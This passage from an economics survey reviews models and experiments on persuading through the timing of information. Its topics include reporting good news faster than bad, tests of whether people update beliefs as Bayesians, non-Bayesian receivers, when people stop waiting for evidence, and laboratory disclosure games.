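A sender can also persuade without false alarms or noise, by sending good news faster than bad. *Timely Information for Strategic Persuasion* (Gundogan and Bastopcu, 2025) is motivated by companies that must not lie to investors but may sometimes lawfully delay an announcement. The sender reports the true state at random times, at rate s when the state is good and rate c when it is bad, and s + c cannot exceed a budget R. The receiver either treats the latest report as still true, or ignores all reports and always assumes the state is bad.

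He follows the reports only if this does not lower his average payoff. The two options differ only while the latest report is good, so what matters is how often the state really is good during those times. That share is (c + α)/(c + α + β). If he needs it to be at least q, the sender must set

c ≥ qβ/(1−q) − α.

The right-hand side doesn't depend on s. The sender's best policy is to report bad news at this minimum rate and use the rest of the budget to report good news. The receiver then does no better than if he ignored her.

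For the antibiotic, with q = 1/2, the firm must report failures at a rate of at least 0.05 a month.

| Budget R, per month | Share of time the hospital uses the drug |
|---|---|
| 0.05 or less | 0 |
| 0.1 | 0.33 |
| 0.2 | 0.50 |
| 0.5 | 0.60 |
| 1 | 0.63 |
| Unlimited | 0.67 |

The limit is the same two-thirds that the greedy policy achieves.

With several sources, the sender must also decide which are worth reporting on, since each requires its own minimum rate of bad news. In an example with five sources, she covers three when R is 10 and four when R is 20. Her payoff is the share of time the receiver assumes the good state, added up over the sources. The paper's formula gives a payoff of 1.53 in the first case and 2.03 in the second. She gains most when the sources are unequal. In another example, with R = 15, her payoff is 0.48 if all five sources are alike and about 2.9 if some are good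 almost half the time and others are rarely good. She needs to report very little bad news about a source that is good almost half the time to keep the receiver's trust.

These gains depend on a receiver who does not draw conclusions from silence. Gundogan and Bastopcu (2026), in *Strategic Persuasion Through Information Timeliness*, point out that when good news travels faster, hearing nothing is a bad sign, and that a fully Bayesian receiver would take this into account, which would weaken the sender's power. With a budget of 0.5, the antibiotic firm reports good news at a rate of 0.45 a month and bad news at 0.05. A Bayesian hospital would stop using the drug 3.9 months after the last good report. If the firm kept the same rates, the hospital would use the drug only about 30 percent of the time instead of 60, less than if the firm announced every change immediately.

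## Do people learn and wait as the models assume?

A hospital that doesn't treat silence as bad news departs from Bayes's rule, which makes the hospital easier to persuade. Most of the earlier results assume that the receiver follows Bayes's rule, so his belief is a martingale. They also assume that if he can choose when to decide, he waits exactly as long as the evidence still to come is worth the delay. Economists have tested both assumptions, though mostly in settings where nobody is trying to persuade anyone.

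### How much should a belief move?

The obvious test is to compare people's beliefs with the correct ones, but outside the laboratory we rarely know what the correct ones are. Augenblick and Rabin (2021), in *Belief Movement, Uncertainty Reduction, and Rational Updating*, found a test that doesn't require them. When a belief changes from p to p′, its movement is (p′ − p)². Its uncertainty is p(1 − p) before the change and p′(1 − p′) after it. Multiplying out gives

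(p′ − p)² − [p(1 − p) − p′(1 − p′)] = (2p − 1)(p − p′).

For a Bayesian, p′ equals p on average, so the right-hand side is zero on average. Expected movement therefore equals the expected reduction in uncertainty, over one step or many.

For example, suppose you watch two coin tosses and want to know whether both will be heads. Your belief starts at 1/4. If the first toss is tails, it falls to 0 and stays there, for a movement of 1/16. If the first toss is heads, it rises to 1/2 and then goes to 0 or 1, for a total movement of 5/16. The average movement is 3/16, which equals the uncertainty you started with, 1/4 × 3/4.

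The equality holds for any evidence, released at any pace, as long as the belief is about a fixed fact. For the regulator, the average total movement equals the variance of its final belief, which was 0.21 for a perfect test and 0.06 for the test the firm prefers. A hospital's belief that an antibiotic works now can drift predictably even if the hospital makes no error, because the drug's effectiveness can change.

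Even one person's record of beliefs can suggest that they aren't updating as a Bayesian would. Augenblick and Rabin show that if a Bayesian starts at 1/2 and eventually learns the truth, total movement exceeds about 2.07 less than 5 percent of the time. Someone whose belief goes from 0.5 to 0.8 and then swings between 0.8 and 0.2 six times exceeds that limit. Low movement is much weaker evidence, because a Bayesian's belief can also move very little. If a candidate will win unless he makes a gaffe, for example, a Bayesian's belief in his victory rises only slightly each day he avoids one.

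### What the records show

Augenblick and Rabin applied the test to three sets of probabilities. In the last column, a Bayesian would score 1 on average.

| Source of the probabilities | Events | Movement divided by uncertainty reduction |
|---|---|---|
| 3,408 volunteer forecasters | 291 geopolitical events | 1.20 |
| Algorithm on the website Fangraphs | 11,753 baseball games | 0.93 |
| Prices on the betting exchange Betfair | 286,257 sporting events | 1.05 |

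The forecasters' beliefs moved 20 percent too much. Random reporting errors could explain this only if their standard deviation were about 13 percentage points at a belief of 0.5, which seems implausibly large. The excess also looks like a personal trait. Among forecasters who made more forecasts than average, a person's excess in the first half of the year had a correlation of 0.71 with their excess in the second half. The organisers paid forecasters for taking part, not for accuracy, so people with more at stake might do better.

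The betting prices came close to the Bayesian standard, and their score fell to 1.01 when Augenblick and Rabin left out very small trades. But a market price combines many people's views, so we can learn little from it about any one receiver.

People's beliefs about their own prospects may move far more. Brown and Chan (2025), in *How Much Can I Make*, applied the test to wage expectations in a nationally representative American survey and found that the movement in beliefs was more than five times the reduction in uncertainty. Their simulations suggest that measurement error alone is unlikely to explain this. People also revised their expectations more when a job offer was better than they had expected.

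The test can detect a mistake but can't identify it. People may give new evidence too much weight, or they may give their previous belief too little, which psychologists call base-rate neglect. In Augenblick and Rabin's simulations, a person sees 20 signals, each correct three times in four, and then learns the truth. Giving each signal about 1.2 times its proper weight raises movement by about 20 percent. So does giving the previous belief slightly less than 95 percent of its proper weight. The test also misses every mistake made from a belief of exactly 1/2, because 2p − 1 is then zero. It rarely detects a wrong prior.

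### Persuading someone who isn't Bayesian

The kind of mistake a receiver makes affects the sender. Suppose the regulator changes its log-odds after each result by 1.2 times the amount Bayes' rule requires. Starting from 0.3, its belief reaches 0.5 when a Bayesian's would be only 0.465. If the firm never gives up, it wins approval with probability 0.3/0.465, or about 65 percent. This exceeds the concave envelope's 60 percent, which is an upper limit only for Bayesian receivers.

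Ten results still move this regulator's belief equally far whether the firm releases them separately or together, because log-odds add. *Divisible Updating* studies updating rules of this kind, in which a fixed transformation turns a person's beliefs into "shadow" beliefs that obey Bayes's rule. Here, the transformation divides the log-odds by 1.2, and the shadow beliefs are a martingale even though the actual beliefs are not.

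With other updating rules, releasing the same information in several steps can itself help the sender. Yang and Yang (2026), in *Stochastic Optimization and Coupling*, consider receivers whose new belief depends only on their previous belief and the belief Bayes's rule would give. If the receiver's rule is divisible, one signal is enough, as with a Bayesian. Otherwise, for at least one payoff function, the sender does strictly better with several stages than with one.

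Suppose the regulator moves only halfway from its previous belief to the one Bayes's rule gives. If the firm runs a single test, it must aim for a Bayesian posterior of 0.7, because halfway from 0.3 to 0.7 is 0.5. Its chance of approval is 0.3/0.7, or 43 percent.

Now let the firm publish its results patient by patient. If the drug works, the regulator's belief always reaches 0.5 eventually. If it doesn't, the quantity (1 − p)⁻³ has no predictable direction, where p is the regulator's belief, so the chance of reaching 0.5 is

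(0.7⁻³ − 1)/(0.5⁻³ − 1) = 0.27.

The overall chance of approval is 0.3 + 0.7 × 0.27, or 49 percent. The firm gains six percentage points by releasing its evidence gradually.

This happens because results that should cancel don't quite cancel. Suppose one result doubles the odds that the drug works and the next halves them. A Bayesian who started at 0.3 returns to 0.3, but this regulator ends at 0.308, or at 0.312 if the bad result comes first. A long trial contains many such pairs, and when the regulator's belief is below 1/2, they slowly push it up.

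The same example shows why the envelope no longer solves the sender's problem. *Sequential Non-Bayesian Persuasion* (2025) points out that different combinations of signals can lead to the same Bayesian posterior but leave a biased receiver with different beliefs. The Bayesian posterior alone is then no longer enough to determine the sender's payoff.

The halfway regulator's caution also helps it make better decisions. It decides correctly 87 percent of the time with the single test and 81 percent with the gradual trial, compared with 70 percent for a Bayesian facing the firm's favourite test. A Bayesian makes the best use of any given evidence, but the sender chooses weaker evidence when she knows the receiver is easier to convince.

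How evidence arrives may matter even more for real people. Augenblick, Lazarus and Thaler (2021), in *Overinference from Weak Signals and Underinference from Strong Signals*, found in an experiment, and in data from betting and financial markets, that people react too much to weak signals and too little to strong ones. A patient-by-patient trial is a stream of weak signals, so an experiment with a few strong signals could be a misleading guide to how a receiver would react to the trial. The finding also suggests that a sender would want to release good news in small pieces and bad news all at once, though this would work only if the receiver didn't learn to treat the format itself as evidence.

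### When do people stop waiting?

An experimenter can study when people stop gathering information, separately from how they update their beliefs, by calculating the beliefs for them. Reshidi, Lizzeri and colleagues (2022), in *Individual and Collective Information Acquisition*, did this with 254 people at Princeton, who each played 30 rounds. In each round, the computer picked one of two equally likely states, A or B, and generated a Brownian signal that drifted up in one state and down in the other. A dot on the screen showed the current probability of A, updated five times a second. A correct guess earned $2, and each minute of waiting cost 40 cents.

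In one treatment, 34 people each decided alone. This is Wald's problem with κ² equal to about 2.8 per minute, and the best rule is to guess as soon as one state reaches a probability of 0.81. In two other treatments, people decided in groups of three, with the same evidence and the same interests. The round ended when two members agreed in one treatment and when all three agreed in the other. The earnings in the table follow from the average beliefs and times.

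| Who decides | Average belief in the chosen state | Average wait | Earnings per round |
|---|---|---|---|
| One person | 0.77 | 34 seconds | $1.32 |
| Two out of three | 0.73 | 23 seconds | $1.31 |
| All three | 0.82 | 47 seconds | $1.33 |
| Best rule | 0.81 | 39 seconds | $1.36 |

Guessing immediately would earn $1.00 on average, so people deciding alone got almost nine-tenths of the possible gain from waiting. But someone who always stopped at 0.77 would lose only about a cent a round, so the experiment can't show that people would find the right threshold when a mistake is expensive.

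The participants' thresholds also fell as they waited, although the best threshold is constant. A person was about as likely to guess at a belief of 0.76 after a minute as at 0.80 at the start. The 2024 online appendix to the published article, *Sequential Sampling by Individuals and Groups* (2025), shows that people waited for beliefs two or three percentage points higher in the second half of the session, but their thresholds still fell within each round despite the practice. People also tended to guess just after the belief had risen quickly, which a rule based only on the current belief would not predict.

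The reason thresholds fall is unclear. A falling threshold can be sensible if people are unsure how much is at stake, but these participants knew their payoffs. They might have been reacting to the money they had already spent on waiting. Reshidi and colleagues doubt this, partly because 31 people in a further treatment, who had to choose their waiting time in advance, chose 42 seconds on average when the best choice was 30.

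If receivers behave this way outside the laboratory, a sender can influence the decision by changing the pace alone. Suppose a receiver at first accepts when his belief reaches 0.8 and rejects when it falls to 0.2. If his belief starts at 0.6, he accepts with probability 0.67. If the evidence comes so slowly that his thresholds narrow to 0.76 and 0.24 before his belief moves much, that probability rises to 0.69. If his belief starts at 0.4, the same narrowing lowers the probability from 0.33 to 0.31. So delay would help a sender whose case the receiver already favours and hurt one whose case he doubts. In the models with constant thresholds, the pace does not affect these probabilities.

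The receiver is often a committee, so it matters how groups decide. Reshidi and colleagues built imaginary groups from the choices of people who had decided alone. Real groups that needed unanimity behaved like the imaginary ones, which wait longer because the most demanding member decides. Real groups that needed two votes decided sooner than their imaginary counterparts. Members may have wanted to vote before the others settled the matter. They may also have expected the others to accept weaker evidence later, which makes waiting less worthwhile. A sender facing a committee might therefore prefer majority rule if she needs only a modest level of belief.

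### Experiments with a sender

In that experiment, a computer produced the evidence and had no stake in the guess. No experiment seems to have let one participant control how fast another receives evidence, so the central prediction of slow persuasion, that slower evidence leads to less evidence in total, has not been tested in the laboratory.

The closest experiment concerns the timing of a single disclosure. *Information disclosure in mitigating moral hazard* (2024) tested a prediction like Ely and Szydlowski's, that an employer should admit a task is hard only once the worker is well into it. Delayed disclosure worked better than immediate disclosure or none when the employer had no option to disclose immediately. The advantage disappeared when the employer could have told the worker at once but chose to wait, because workers reacted to the intention behind the choice.

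This fits poorly with the theory, which assumes that receivers don't hold the sender's motives against her. A phone user who is barely willing to keep reading would leave if he resented the platform's delay even slightly, so the platform would have to offer more than the models predict to keep him.

Experiments on one-off persuasion can at least show whether people understand commitment. *Rules and Commitment in Communication* (Fréchette, Lizzeri and Perego, 2019) compares messages that the receiver can verify with messages that he can't. In theory, commitment should make unverifiable messages more informative, because nobody would otherwise believe them, and verifiable messages less informative, because the receiver would otherwise infer bad news from silence. Participants responded to commitment in the predicted directions, though the sizes of the effects differed from the predictions.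 These results support the static model's account of commitment, but they don't show whether a receiver would believe a promise about evidence due next year, or whether a sender would keep it.

*An Experimental Study of Dynamic Disclosure Games* (Dong and Huang, 2026) is a registered plan for an experiment with 360 participants, half of them senders, whose evidence arrives in two stages. A sender draws balls from two urns, where green is good news, red is bad news and white is no news. She can show what she has after the first draw or wait for the second. The receiver then guesses the state. Theory predicts that disclosing early hurts the sender. In the control treatments the draws are the same but she has only one chance to disclose, so a comparison would show whether the opportunity to disclose early changes what people do. The registration, last updated in March 2026, reports no results.
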